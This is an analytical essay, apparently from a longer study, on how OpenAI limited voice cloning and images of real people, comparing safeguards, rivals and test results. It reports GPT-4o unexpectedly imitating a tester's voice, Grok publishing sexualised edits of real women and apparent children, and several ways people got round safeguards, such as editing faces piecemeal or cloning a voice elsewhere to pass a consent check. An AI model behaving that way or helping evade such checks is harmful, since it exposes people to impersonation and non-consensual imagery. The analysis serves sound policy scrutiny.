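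OpenAI had planned a wider release. BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025) relays a TechCrunch report that OpenAI meant to launch the model for developers on 7 March 2024 under the name Custom Voices, and had already set prices. It planned to admit up to 100 developers, favouring apps with a social benefit. The Japan Times (2024) reported that OpenAI cut this to about 10 after hearing from policymakers, industry experts, educators and people in creative work. So OpenAI tightened the limit shortly before the announcement, holding back a product that was nearly ready to sell.

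OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes how the chosen partners used the model. HeyGen, which makes video avatars for businesses, translated speakers into other languages in their own voices. Doctors at the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using the soundtrack of a video she had made for school. Partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. They could not let their own users create voices. OpenAI watermarked all the audio with a hidden signal that identifies its source.

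In May 2025 OpenAI was still testing Voice Engine with a small group of partners, and gave no date for a wider release.

### What OpenAI wanted to happen first

In the March 2024 announcement, OpenAI named two safeguards that it thought should accompany any developer's broad release of voice cloning. It also called for four changes in the rest of society, but did not promise to release Voice Engine once they had happened, so they were closer to advice than to conditions.

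| What OpenAI asked for | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A check that the speaker knowingly takes part | OpenAI requires one for every voice copied from a recording |
| A "no-go" list that blocks voices too similar to those of prominent people | OpenAI forbids imitating public figures, but its developer guide describes no such list |
| An end to voice authentication at banks | Incomplete in July 2025 |
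| Policies to protect people's voices | Some, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 |
| Public education about deceptive AI content | OpenAI set no target |
| Ways to trace the origin of audio | Partial; OpenAI watermarks some of its own |

Voice authentication lets callers into an account if their voice matches a stored recording. It becomes dangerous as soon as anyone sells good voice clones, so banks needed to drop it regardless of what OpenAI did with Voice Engine. In July 2025, Sam Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions still accepted it and that this terrified him.

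OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that on 31 July 2026 the company began watermarking speech from GPT-Live, its newest voice model, and extended its public checking tool to audio. The tool looks for OpenAI's signals, so it could miss a clone made with another company's software. It also offers little protection during a phone call, when the victim has to decide within minutes whether to send money.

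OpenAI widened access to cloning in December 2025 without reporting on any of these points. The decision may still have been right, since the consent check addresses the most direct risk, but outsiders can't tell whether the 2024 list influenced it.

### Cloning for approved customers

In *Updates for developers building with voice*, Salama (2025) announced "broader access" to Custom Voices on 22 December 2025, 633 days after OpenAI revealed Voice Engine. The product was for organisations that wanted a "unique brand voice" for a support line or an avatar. OpenAI limited it to eligible customers, citing safety, and told others to contact its sales team. It did not publish the eligibility criteria.

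Neither that announcement nor OpenAI's current guide mentions Voice Engine. The 2025 product and Voice Engine are plainly related in purpose, since OpenAI described Voice Engine in 2024 as a model for creating custom voices, and its original product name was reportedly Custom Voices. But the 2025 product runs on newer speech models, and OpenAI has not said whether they use any part of Voice Engine. The safest conclusion is that OpenAI now lets more customers create custom voices, but never gave Voice Engine itself a general release.

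By October 2026 there were two ways to make a new voice. One is to copy a voice from a recording, which requires an approved customer to upload two files. In the first, the speaker reads a fixed sentence, which in English starts "I am the owner of this voice" and then gives consent to a synthetic model. OpenAI accepts the sentence in 16 languages and rejects any departure from the script. The second file is the sample to copy, which must come from the same speaker. An organisation can make up to 20 such voices. The maximum sample length rose from 30 seconds in OpenAI's August guide to 60 seconds in October, which should allow closer copies.

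The check stops the easiest kind of abuse. Someone who has a podcast clip of a colleague can't use it to clone the colleague's voice, because the colleague never read out the required sentence. A fraudster could get round this by cloning the victim with another company's tool and having the clone read the sentence. Both files would then be in the same voice, and OpenAI's guide describes no test for synthetic recordings. But the fraudster would already have a clone, and would still need OpenAI's approval as a customer.

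Another weakness is that the consent sentence permits OpenAI to build a model of the voice without naming the customer who will use it or the purpose. A customer may also use one consent recording to create several voices. Microsoft, which sells a similar service, has speakers state their own name and that of the company that will use the voice. This makes a recording harder to reuse elsewhere, but doesn't limit what the company makes the voice say.

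The other way to make a voice is to describe it in words, without a recording. OpenAI's *Changelog* dates this feature to 16 October 2026, 931 days after the Voice Engine announcement. Any API customer can now describe a voice, including its accent, pitch, roughness and apparent age, and OpenAI generates a match. The customer must describe an adult and may not ask for a named person or a fictional character. Creating a voice is free, and an organisation can keep up to 100.

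This ended the restriction to preset voices for API customers but left the stricter limit on cloning in place. Generating a voice from a description overlaps with cloning more than the rules suggest, because a user could describe a well-known voice without naming its owner, listen to the result and keep adjusting the wording. OpenAI warns that the generated voices may not be unique. Nobody has published a test of how close this method can get to a real person's voice.

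### How GPT-4o keeps to one voice

GPT-4o posed a harder problem than Voice Engine because customers speak to it and it could copy what it hears. OpenAI gives the model a sample of the chosen preset voice in the system message, a set of instructions that users do not see. During training, all the example answers were in the voice of that sample. GPT-4o therefore learned to imitate the approved recording rather than the user's voice.

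The limit sometimes failed. In a clip that OpenAI published with its system card, the model suddenly exclaims "No!" and then continues in a voice resembling the tester's. OpenAI linked some of these cases to very short, often inaudible messages, which a user might send by coughing or by talking in a noisy car. Training had made cloning unlikely, but the clip shows that the model could still do it.

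OpenAI relies on its voice classifier to catch such failures. OpenAI reported a precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages, and a recall (the share of real deviations caught) of 1.0 for both.

We can't tell from these figures how often the classifier interrupts an ordinary user, because that depends on how rare the real cases are, as with the detector for GPT-2's text. Suppose OpenAI tested 1,000 conversations with a wrong voice and 1,000 without. A classifier with these scores would stop all of the first group and about 42 of the second. But suppose only one conversation in 1,000 contains a wrong voice in everyday use. Out of 100,000 conversations, the classifier would correctly stop 100 and needlessly stop about 4,200, so its precision would fall to about 2%.

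OpenAI probably would not have launched a product that ended one in 24 normal conversations. Its test probably contained a much larger share of normal conversations than this example, which would imply fewer false alarms, but OpenAI did not publish that share. It acknowledged that the classifier ended more conversations than necessary in languages other than English, and its sample covered only about 20 of the most widely spoken languages.

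A recall of 1.0 also means little without a sample size. If a classifier misses none of n wrong voices, its true miss rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. That is 3% for 100 examples and 0.1% for 3,000. OpenAI's test examples included other preset voices, human recordings and clips in which the model had picked up a voice from the user. OpenAI did not mention any attempts to fool the classifier with a voice halfway between the preset and a target.

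OpenAI has since published less on this point. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that testers tried the new model without the surrounding safeguards and found early on that it already followed the rules on cloning and impersonation. OpenAI then concentrated on other risks, such as sexual content and emotional dependence. The early finding is encouraging, but the card gives no precision or recall figures for voices, so outsiders cannot compare GPT-Live's protection with GPT-4o's. In ChatGPT, the model still offers only predefined voices, now nine of them.

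### The withdrawal of Sky

Preset voices prevent customers from imitating people, but the developer still has to choose the voices. One of ChatGPT's first five, Sky, caused a dispute in May 2024, when OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o. Many viewers thought it sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*, and Altman posted the word "her" that day. Johansson said she had declined an offer to voice ChatGPT and that Sky was "eerily similar" to her (Grantham-Philips, 2024, *Scarlett Johansson says she’s ‘shocked, angered and in disbelief’ over Sam Altman*). She hired lawyers, who wrote to Altman asking how OpenAI had made the Sky voice.

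OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) gives the company's account of the timeline. OpenAI's casting directors issued a call for actors on 10 May 2023 and received over 400 submissions within a week. The five chosen actors recorded their voices in June and July. On 11 September, Altman first spoke to Johansson about becoming a sixth voice, and she declined a week later. He approached her team again on 10 May 2024, three days before the GPT-4o demonstration. OpenAI paused Sky on 19 May, 237 days after launching it.

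If these dates are right, OpenAI did not hire Sky's actress to replace Johansson after she refused. The dates don't show whether anyone had Johansson in mind during the casting. OpenAI said the actress used her natural speaking voice and that it never intended a resemblance. It withheld her name for privacy, which made the account harder to check.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had recommended a no-go list for voices too similar to those of prominent people, but it did not say how similar is too similar. Sky shows why that threshold is hard to set. A list strict enough to exclude Sky might also keep an actress from getting work because she happens to sound like someone more famous, while a looser list would have allowed Sky and the public would still have objected. Consent from the person recorded does not resolve the objection of someone else who thinks the result sounds like her.

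The dispute came during a slow launch. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o's speech feature to a few paying customers in late June. On 25 June it said it needed another month, and that all ChatGPT Plus subscribers should get access in the autumn, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT fans are furious as OpenAI delays rollout of next-gen Voice Mode* (2024). Engadget's *OpenAI has delayed its seductive ChatGPT voice assistants* (2024) quoted OpenAI's reasons, which included improving refusals of certain content and preparing its servers for millions of users. The small trial began at the end of July, as CIOL reported, and OpenAI started the wider rollout to Plus subscribers on 24 September, 134 days after the demonstration. The restriction to preset voices remained after the launch and is still in place now that GPT-4o's voice mode is no longer ChatGPT's default.

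### What others offered at the same time

When OpenAI announced Voice Engine, several start-ups already sold voice cloning, some of them to the general public (Fortune, 2024). The best known was ElevenLabs, which had recently raised $80 million and claimed users at more than 40% of the 500 largest American companies, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Voice Engine would have been much cheaper but offered fewer ways to customise the result.

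People could also run cloning software on their own computers, where no provider could enforce a consent check. In late 2023 the German start-up Coqui published the weights of XTTS-v2, which copies a voice from a six-second clip. Coqui closed soon afterwards, but the model remained available to download.

Like OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta withheld voice-cloning models. In January 2023 Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, which could imitate a speaker from three seconds of audio. They warned that people might use such a model to impersonate someone or fool voice identification. That June Meta announced Voicebox, which needed only two seconds, and withheld both the model and its code because of possible misuse. But both companies published their methods, and other programmers soon built and shared their own versions of VALL-E. As with GPT-2, skilled people could use the published method to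 reproduce the ability without the company's model. Microsoft also later sold cloning through its cloud business, with the spoken consent described above.

Three of the richest AI developers thus declined to give the public a voice-cloning model in the same 15 months, but the public still had access to several. This supports the objection that such limits are futile, at least as a way to keep the ability scarce. Small companies could build the technology, and large developers could not stop them by holding back their own models.

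The large companies' caution did not set a standard for other companies either. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, examined six voice-cloning services. When its researchers made clones from public audio, four of the services, including ElevenLabs, had no technical means of ensuring that the speaker had agreed. Users typically only had to tick a box saying they had the right to copy the voice. A year earlier, OpenAI had called for services to verify the speaker's consent.

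### Fraud while OpenAI waited

The harm OpenAI feared was already happening. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an imitation of President Joe Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The security company Pindrop concluded that ElevenLabs' technology had probably produced the audio. In mid-2025, the US State Department warned its diplomats that an impostor had used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice in messages to foreign ministers and American politicians.

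Such clones are convincing. In a 2025 study in *Scientific Reports*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid played people pairs of recordings and asked whether both came from the same speaker. When one was real and the other was an AI copy of that voice, listeners said yes about 80% of the time. When asked whether a single recording was artificial, they recognised clones only about 60% of the time. A frightened relative on the telephone would probably do worse, because listeners in an experiment know that they may be hearing fakes.

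The amount of fraud is harder to measure. BGR cited reports that voice cloning was the third fastest-growing scam of 2024, but a fast-growing scam can still be rare. Victims often can't tell whether the voice was a clone, a human mimic or a stranger on a bad line, and few could say which software made a clone. Criminals and political tricksters did use voice clones while OpenAI withheld its own cloning tool, but the evidence doesn't show how many more victims there would have been if OpenAI had sold it.

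### What one company's restraint can change

OpenAI's decision to hold back Voice Engine did little to hinder professional fraudsters. It probably mattered more for people who would never look for a cloning service but might try a button in an app they already had. BGR's writer worried about ordinary users who would clone a friend's voice for fun and make it say something awful. By July 2026 more than 150 million people a week were talking to ChatGPT or dictating to it, so even a small share of careless or malicious users would be many people. Clark's judgement on GPT-2, that misuse spread once products became easy to use, supports this view.

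OpenAI was also withholding live conversation in a cloned voice, which its rivals could not fully match in 2024. GPT-4o replied to speech in about a third of a second on average, roughly as fast as a person, and could change its tone on request. With cloning added, it could have answered a suspicious grandmother's questions in a stolen voice, which a recording can't do. A criminal could assemble a similar system from a separate language model and a cloning tool, but OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) notes that each handoff between models adds delay. This advantage is the strongest argument that the limit reduced harm, though nobody has tested it, and it will shrink as other companies' speech models improve. A limit on recordings also doesn't stop systems that can imitate a voice without one, such as ByteDance's video generator Seedance, which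 could do so from a photograph of the person.

The announcement itself may have done some good. OpenAI had shown the technology to senior policymakers in 2023, and in 2024 it told the public that banks should not rely on voices to identify customers. An unreleased model from a famous company can draw attention to a danger that a dozen start-ups had already created. But the warning would have been just as true if OpenAI had released the model, and Altman's remarks in 2025 suggest that some banks had not followed this advice.

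But the limit also harmed people with a good reason to clone a voice, often their own. The young patient got hers back because her doctors were among OpenAI's few partners. Other patients could turn to a rival's product, so rivals reduced both the harm done by OpenAI's limit and the protection it gave. When OpenAI widened access, it did so for companies that wanted a voice for their brand. Access required a request through a sales team, which suits those companies better than someone who is about to lose the ability to speak.

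### Why this limit has lasted

This limit has lasted longer than Hermle and Leicht's prediction that companies drop safety policies once they become inconvenient would suggest. Rivals were selling the ability before OpenAI announced it and kept selling it throughout. OpenAI has still not made it generally available, and that period is already more than three times as long as the 264 days for which it withheld the full GPT-2.

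The simplest explanation is that the limit lost OpenAI few sales. Most customers want an assistant with a pleasant voice and do not care whose it is. Preset voices gave them that, so OpenAI could sell speech to nearly everyone while withholding cloning. The refusal to identify faces in photos likewise lost few sales.

Vetting customers further reduced the cost of the limit. The customers who would pay most for cloning are businesses, and they are few enough to approve one at a time, so after December 2025 OpenAI could earn money from them without opening the tool to the public. OpenAI did not have this option with GPT-2, because nobody could recall the model's weights once they were published.

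OpenAI also had legal reasons to fear voice cloning, since a person whose voice is cloned may take legal action. Johansson got Sky withdrawn within a week of the demonstration, even though Sky was not a copy of her voice. If customers could clone anyone, OpenAI might face such complaints every day. Spammers using GPT-2 would not have threatened any particular person in this way. Limiting cloning served both OpenAI's legal interest and the people cloning might harm, which makes the limit more likely to last than one based on good intentions alone.

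Cloning may also have been a low priority for OpenAI, which had many other products to launch. The abandoned plan of March 2024 counts against this, because OpenAI had already chosen a name, set prices and briefed reporters before it cut the number of developers by about nine-tenths. Outside criticism seems to have changed its mind. But a company that stops a launch for safety may leave it stopped for other reasons, and OpenAI did not say between mid-2024 and December 2025 what was still preventing the launch, so both explanations remain possible.

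The case therefore refutes the strongest version of the argument from competition, in which any limit falls once a rival sells the same thing. It doesn't show that OpenAI would keep a limit that was losing it many customers. OpenAI has also only widened access since 2024, first from about 10 developers to eligible businesses, and then by offering invented voices to everyone with an API account. The remaining barrier is an approval process whose criteria OpenAI has not published. OpenAI could start approving nearly every applicant without changing the written rule, and outsiders could detect this only from figures on how many customers it accepts and turns away.

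## Do better safeguards or competitors end a limit? Real faces in image generators

OpenAI has kept voice cloning from ordinary customers for years while smaller companies sold it. Its limits on pictures of real people did not last as long. In September 2022 it began to let users of its image generator DALL·E 2 upload photographs of faces, four weeks after Stability AI published Stable Diffusion, a rival with few restrictions. OpenAI credited better safety filters for the change. But it kept its block on pictures of public figures for another two and a half years while facing the same competition. Comparing these two image limits helps show how much rivals and safeguards each contributed to ending them.

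### Three limits on faces

News reports often confuse three things that OpenAI has withheld, which are realistic faces of any kind, the use of uploaded photographs, and the depiction of public figures. Realistic faces include those of people who don't exist, which can be used on fake profiles but harm no identifiable person. Uploading a photograph lets a user alter the image of a particular person, such as a friend, a former partner or the user. Depicting public figures requires no upload, because an image generator learns famous faces from its training pictures and can draw them from a name.

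OpenAI opened a preview of DALL·E 2 to a small group on 6 April 2022 and at first barred testers from sharing realistic faces. In late June, Vice reported that OpenAI had emailed testers to say they could now share realistic faces of invented people. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* described the change as permission to generate such faces as well as share them. Either way, the limit had lasted about 12 weeks.

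OpenAI tightened two other rules to relax this one. Its email said the system now automatically rejected attempts to depict public figures and blocked uploads of human faces. Some testers had evidently been using photographs of themselves, because OpenAI later acknowledged that they missed doing so.

The upload block lasted about another 12 weeks. A post reproduced by PetaPixel shows a user making variations of his own photograph on 19 September, and Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people’s faces* (2022) reported the change the next day. DALL·E 2 was still open only to invited users, who numbered more than a million. OpenAI dropped the waiting list later that month, allowing anyone to sign up.

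The block on public figures survived until 25 March 2025, about 33 months after OpenAI automated it.

| | DALL·E 2 (April 2022) | DALL·E 3 (October 2023) | GPT-4o (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic faces of invented people | Withheld for about 12 weeks | Allowed | Allowed |
| Photographs of real people | Blocked from late June to 19 September 2022 | Text requests only at launch | Allowed for adults; no editing of realistic pictures of children |
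| Public figures | Blocked | Blocked | Adults allowed unless they opt out |

Uploads were briefly not an issue with DALL·E 3, because it worked from written descriptions and customers couldn't give it photographs of faces or anything else.

### September 2022

In an email to users that Creative Bloq quoted, OpenAI explained why it had ended the upload block. People had told the company that they missed trying out outfits and hairstyles on themselves and changing the backgrounds of family photos. A reconstructive surgeon had been using DALL·E 2 to help patients picture the results of an operation. Filmmakers wanted to edit images of scenes with people in them.

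These requests are evidence of demand, but they don't show that the feature had become safer. According to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces*, OpenAI said it had made its filters better at rejecting sexual, political and violent content, reduced false alarms, and built new ways to detect and respond to misuse. OpenAI gave no before-and-after figures.

The filters also dealt with only part of the danger. A filter for sexual content may stop someone from turning a colleague's photo into a nude, but it won't block a fake picture of that colleague having dinner with a woman he has never met. For such cases, OpenAI relied on its terms of use, which forbade uploading pictures of people without their consent. Neither PetaPixel nor Creative Bloq could see how the company would enforce that rule.

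On the other hand, the block was already failing. Creative Bloq reported that many people had got round it, for example by editing a face in sections so that the system didn't recognise it as one. A block like this hinders honest users, who give up at the first refusal, more than people determined to make a fake. Ending it therefore removed less protection than the rule appeared to provide.

Stable Diffusion made the block even less useful. Stability AI published the model's weights on 22 August, and anyone with a suitable computer could then alter a photograph without OpenAI's permission. PetaPixel wrote that the model had almost no safety filters, and described OpenAI as the more brand-friendly company. Creative Bloq thought pressure from users and the example of less cautious rivals had probably been a big influence on OpenAI's decision to lift the block. OpenAI's published explanation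 mentioned the users but not the rivals.

OpenAI made much the same safety argument that month when it removed DALL·E's waitlist. *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) again cites more robust filters and new techniques for detecting misuse. By then more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day, and OpenAI was testing an API with several customers. The filters may well have justified both decisions, but a company that wanted to open its product quickly would also judge its safety work ready each time, and no outsider could check whether it was.

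### How DALL·E 3 blocked public figures

OpenAI was still trying to prevent any picture of a public figure when it published the *DALL·E 3 System Card* on 3 October 2023, and by then it had more ways of doing so. DALL·E 3 worked inside ChatGPT, which rewrote each request before passing it to the image generator. ChatGPT's instructions, which The Decoder published, prohibited images of politicians and other public figures. If a famous name got through anyway, the rewriting was meant to remove it, so a request for a particular senator could reach the generator as a request for an unnamed politician. OpenAI also kept lists of blocked words and used a classifier to check the finished picture.

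In OpenAI's test of the combination, none of 500 artificial prompts produced a public figure, The Decoder reported. By the usual rule of thumb, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, provided the prompts resemble what users would try. Some users would try more inventive prompts. OpenAI's testers found they could sometimes get around the protections against misleading photographs by asking for a picture in the style of security-camera footage.

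So in late 2023 OpenAI had looser competitors and a block that worked. It kept the block for another 539 days.

### From a block to an opt-out list

OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025, and it could draw many famous people from their names. OpenAI said in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) that it would no longer block pictures of adult public figures. It would still try to block realistic pictures of public figures who were minors, and any violent, hateful or erotic images that broke its rules. Public figures could opt out of being depicted.

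OpenAI's main reason was that a complete block also prevents educational, historical, satirical and political pictures, such as an image of a recent president for a lesson. Joanne Jang, whose argument against broad bans also guided this launch, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that "more precise technical levers" had made the looser rules possible.

The old block also became harder to defend because GPT-4o could edit uploaded photographs, including photographs of adults. If OpenAI had kept deleting politicians' names from written requests, a user could have uploaded a politician's picture and asked for changes. To prevent this, OpenAI would have had to recognise famous faces in uploads or ban uploaded faces altogether. Instead, it applied the same safeguards to written requests and uploads, so the rules depended much more on what a picture showed than on who was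 in it.

OpenAI still did not allow users to edit photographs of children. It built a classifier that sorts each upload into one of three groups: no realistic person, a realistic adult or a realistic child. In a test on nearly 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97% of the 1,113 pictures of children, missing about 33, but only 78% of the pictures of adults. OpenAI had set it to treat doubtful cases as children, so some young-looking adults could not edit photographs of themselves. This restricts users much less than banning every face would, and is a good example of the narrower kind of safeguard that Jang had in mind.

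Evidence that the safeguards were precise in other areas was mixed. OpenAI built an automatic test from thousands of conversations in which outside testers had attacked the system. In this test, checks on prompts and finished images, used alone, let through forbidden pictures 4.5% of the time and wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When ChatGPT could also decline requests itself, the rate of forbidden pictures fell to 2.9%, but the rate of wrong refusals rose to 14.4%. In the part of the test that covered violent, abusive and hateful pictures, the full system wrongly refused about one acceptable request in five.

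On prompts meant to resemble everyday use, wrongful refusals fell to 0.7%, but forbidden pictures got through 6.8% of the time. OpenAI did not report a separate result for public figures, although its rule on them was the one it was relaxing most. It also warned that some bullying would be apparent only to the victim. For example, a picture of a man with a particular brand of biscuit may be cruel to him in a way that a classifier would miss.

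### How the opt-out works

OpenAI's addendum offers the opt-out to public figures, while Jang described it as open to anyone the models can depict. The difference is smaller in practice, because GPT-4o can draw someone from a name only if it has learned that person's face. Private people are at risk mainly from uploaded photographs, and a list of forbidden names doesn't block a photograph with no name attached.

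An opt-out that also covered uploads would need face recognition. OpenAI would have to store a picture of each person on the list, or measurements taken from one, and compare every uploaded face with them. This would bring back the privacy problem that led the company to train GPT-4 not to identify people. The addendum does not state whether the opt-out covers uploads, how to join the list, or what proof of identity OpenAI requires.

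Willison wondered at the launch whether many public figures would rush to opt out. OpenAI has not reported how many people have asked to, how quickly it acts on requests, or how often the block fails for someone on the list. Its system cards for two later image generators, Images 2.0 and Images 2.5, do not mention the opt-out, so it is unclear whether it still works as OpenAI described it in 2025.

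OpenAI had protected public figures in DALL·E 3 whether or not they asked it to. BGR objected to how easily ChatGPT would now make deepfakes, realistic fake images of real people.

### What rivals allowed, and what the dates can show

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was already offering much looser image generation. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* reported that its Grok 3 model put almost no restrictions on pictures, and suspected that this had influenced OpenAI. Google's position is less clear. BusinessGhana's *ChatGPT's image generation feature gets an upgrade* described the image feature of Gemini 2.0 Flash as having few guardrails, but its examples were the removal of watermarks and pictures of copyrighted characters. They show that Google was lax about copyright that month, not that it let people depict politicians.

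The Decoder also reported that American opinion was turning against content moderation and that AI companies were under pressure to make their products "less woke". These political pressures might lead a company to relax its rules on satire even if it had no rivals and its filters had not changed.

Stable Diffusion had hardly any restrictions on real people, but its competition ended only one of OpenAI's two remaining limits in the autumn of 2022. OpenAI dropped its upload block and kept its limit on politicians, probably because the upload block frustrated more customers. Nearly everyone has photographs of themselves or their family that they might want to change, while far fewer customers need a picture of a head of state. OpenAI could also present its caution about politicians as an advantage to advertisers and schools, who had their own reasons to avoid a scandal. OpenAI's preset voices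 and its refusal to name strangers in photographs lasted for a similar reason.

OpenAI ended the block on face uploads four weeks after Stable Diffusion's release, which suggests that competition played a part. But OpenAI had already been opening DALL·E 2 to more people for months. Its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) announced in May that OpenAI would admit up to 1,000 new users a week, and by September OpenAI had admitted over a million. Face uploads might have returned that month anyway. The filters may also have improved during those four weeks, in which case the timing would fit either competition or better safeguards.

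The March 2025 change is even harder to interpret. The new rules came with a new model, so OpenAI had to decide at launch what the model would draw, whatever xAI was doing. It loosened some rules but also began refusing requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, which a company trying only to match Grok would be unlikely to do. It still allowed the styles of studios, and users soon posted large numbers of imitations of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli.

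Comparing test results would give better evidence than comparing dates, but OpenAI changed its definition of failure when it changed the rule. In 2023, any recognisable picture of a president counted as a failure. In 2025, the same picture counted as a success unless it was violent, sexual or otherwise forbidden. The two scores could therefore be equal even if the 2025 system produced far more pictures of presidents.

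In 2022, OpenAI most plausibly lifted the upload block when it did because of user demand, which a free alternative had strengthened. Better filters alone do not explain why it acted that September. The filters probably did determine what it still refused, since competition alone does not explain why public figures stayed off limits. In 2025, a change of opinion inside the company probably mattered as much as competition or better filters. Jang's essay argues at length that the old rules were wrong, which would have been unnecessary if OpenAI had merely been waiting for better technology.

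### Three points at which OpenAI checks a picture

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o's image generator several times. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (21 April 2026) warned that the new model's greater realism could make deepfakes more convincing, including political and sexual ones, and described three checks.

Classifiers check each request before it reaches the image generator and can refuse it. If the request passes, a separate model that OpenAI trained to reason about its content rules checks all the text and pictures the generator is about to use. The same model checks the finished picture before the user sees it and can block it. A request for a picture of a politician in a prison cell could fail any of these checks, but it could also pass them all, because the rules allow satire.

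Images 2.5 followed in September. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes an added check that considers the uploaded picture and the written request together. This is particularly relevant to real people, because the picture and the request can each be harmless alone but abusive in combination. For example, a user could upload a holiday photo of a classmate and ask for the classmate's coat to be changed into underwear, an instruction that would be harmless if the picture showed a shop dummy.

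OpenAI also marks its pictures so that others can trace them. In 2025 it attached a record of each picture's origin in a standard format called C2PA. It added an invisible watermark with Images 2.0 and adopted Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark with 2.5. These marks help journalists and platforms identify fakes, but they do little for someone whose classmates are laughing at a picture they already know is fake.

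OpenAI launched the current version, Images 2.6, on 4 November 2026, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for the model. Images 2.6 can also animate pictures as short looping GIFs. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people now create 4 billion images a week with the company's products. Per day, that is roughly 290 times as many as people created with DALL·E 2 in September 2022.

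### How well the checks work

To test Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce every kind of forbidden picture and let the model generate 3,112 images. Another AI model judged each image ten times, and the consensus of those judgements was that 685 images (22%) broke the rules. OpenAI then measured how many of those 685 its checks would have stopped.

| Images 2.0, standard mode | Images | Share of the 685 violations |
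|---|---|---|
| Caught by the check on images | 598 | 87.3% |
| Caught only by the check on prompts | 60 | 8.8% |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 | 96.1% |
| Missed by both | 27 | 3.9% |

The check on prompts caught 529 of the 685 violations (77%), but the check on images would have stopped 469 of those anyway. The other 60 were 69% of the 87 pictures that got past the image check, so the prompt check's success rate on these was not far below its overall rate. This is encouraging, because two checks that missed the same pictures would add little to each other.

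OpenAI's headline result was that 99.1% of the 3,112 attempts ended safely. That figure includes 2,427 attempts in which the model produced an acceptable picture from a prompt meant to cause a violation, so most of the safe outcomes did not come from the checks. The share of violations the checks missed, 3.9%, is a better measure of their performance.

A slower mode, in which the model reasons and can search the web before it draws, shows why the distinction matters. OpenAI had trained this mode to turn a harmful request into a harmless picture where possible. It produced only 464 violations in 6,944 attempts (6.7%), so OpenAI had to repeat its prompts to collect enough of them. But the checks missed 58 of the 464 (12.5%), about three times the share missed in standard mode. The proportion of safe outcomes was 99.2%, almost the same as in standard mode. Perhaps the remaining violations were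 subtle, so both the model and the checks failed to recognise them as harmful.

In September OpenAI ran Images 2.0 and two versions of Images 2.5 on the same set of hostile prompts. Images 2.0 showed the user a forbidden picture 1.64% of the time, compared with 1.41% for Flare, the smaller 2.5 model, and 1.09% for Sunburst, the larger one. OpenAI found that neither improvement over Images 2.0 was statistically significant. It used McNemar's test, which takes only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes and checks whether they favour one model by more than chance would explain. So few prompts led to a forbidden picture from any of the models that chance remained a reasonable explanation for the differences.

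The failure rate for sexual pictures fell fourfold, from 2.07% to 0.52%. OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts, but those percentages would fit a drop from four failures to one in a set of 193. Three fewer failures would be weak evidence that women in uploaded photographs are any safer. A test that small could also easily miss a real improvement, so the result isn't evidence that the new checks don't work.

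In April, Images 2.0 let through a forbidden picture in 27 of 3,112 attempts, or 0.9%. In September's test, the same generator did so nearly twice as often. The generator did not necessarily get worse, because OpenAI used different prompts and reported the results differently. Only the September figures allow a fair comparison between generators, because all the models were given the same prompts.

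Both tests cover all of OpenAI's rules, from gore to extremist propaganda, which is their greatest weakness for judging the limits on real faces. OpenAI did not break down the April result by subject. In September it placed "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a category called "Other", along with religious figures, religious satire and attempts to trick the system. The failure rate in that category was 1.64% for Sunburst and 2.08% for Images 2.0. But a fake nude of a real woman might be counted under "Sexual", and a fake image of a candidate's arrest under "Political", so nobody outside OpenAI can work out from these figures how often the checks fail to protect real people.

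The tests also leave out harmless requests. OpenAI published figures for wrongful refusals in 2025 but not for Images 2.0 or 2.5, so the checks may have become stricter, more accurate or both.

Even a low failure rate can mean many pictures at OpenAI's scale. If one in 10,000 of the 4 billion weekly images came from a prompt as hostile as those in the tests, there would be 400,000 such attempts a week. If 1% of them succeeded, 4,000 forbidden pictures would reach users. The one in 10,000 is a guess, and OpenAI has not published the real share. The company suspends some accounts that repeatedly misuse its tools, which should reduce that share.

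### Harm after the change

OpenAI promised in March 2025 to monitor how people used the freedom to depict public figures and to adjust its rules if necessary. Its system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 describe more monitoring but not its results. They don't include the number of takedowns, accounts closed for faking real people, or complaints from people in the pictures.

In December 2025 Wired reported that people were exchanging instructions for using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to turn photographs of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis, and that simple requests had worked in its own limited tests. The safeguards could therefore fail to prevent sexual pictures made without consent, against which OpenAI had promised extra protection. This evidence doesn't show how often they failed, or whether the people who did this would otherwise have used one of the many "nudify" apps.

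A far larger case began that same month with Grok, a chatbot that users of X, Musk's social network, could ask to edit photographs other people had posted. Many asked it to put women into bikinis or transparent clothes, and Grok published the results in replies to the original posts, where the women's friends and colleagues could see them. Some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised pictures in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group did not look at the requests behind the images, so its total includes invented people as well as real ones.

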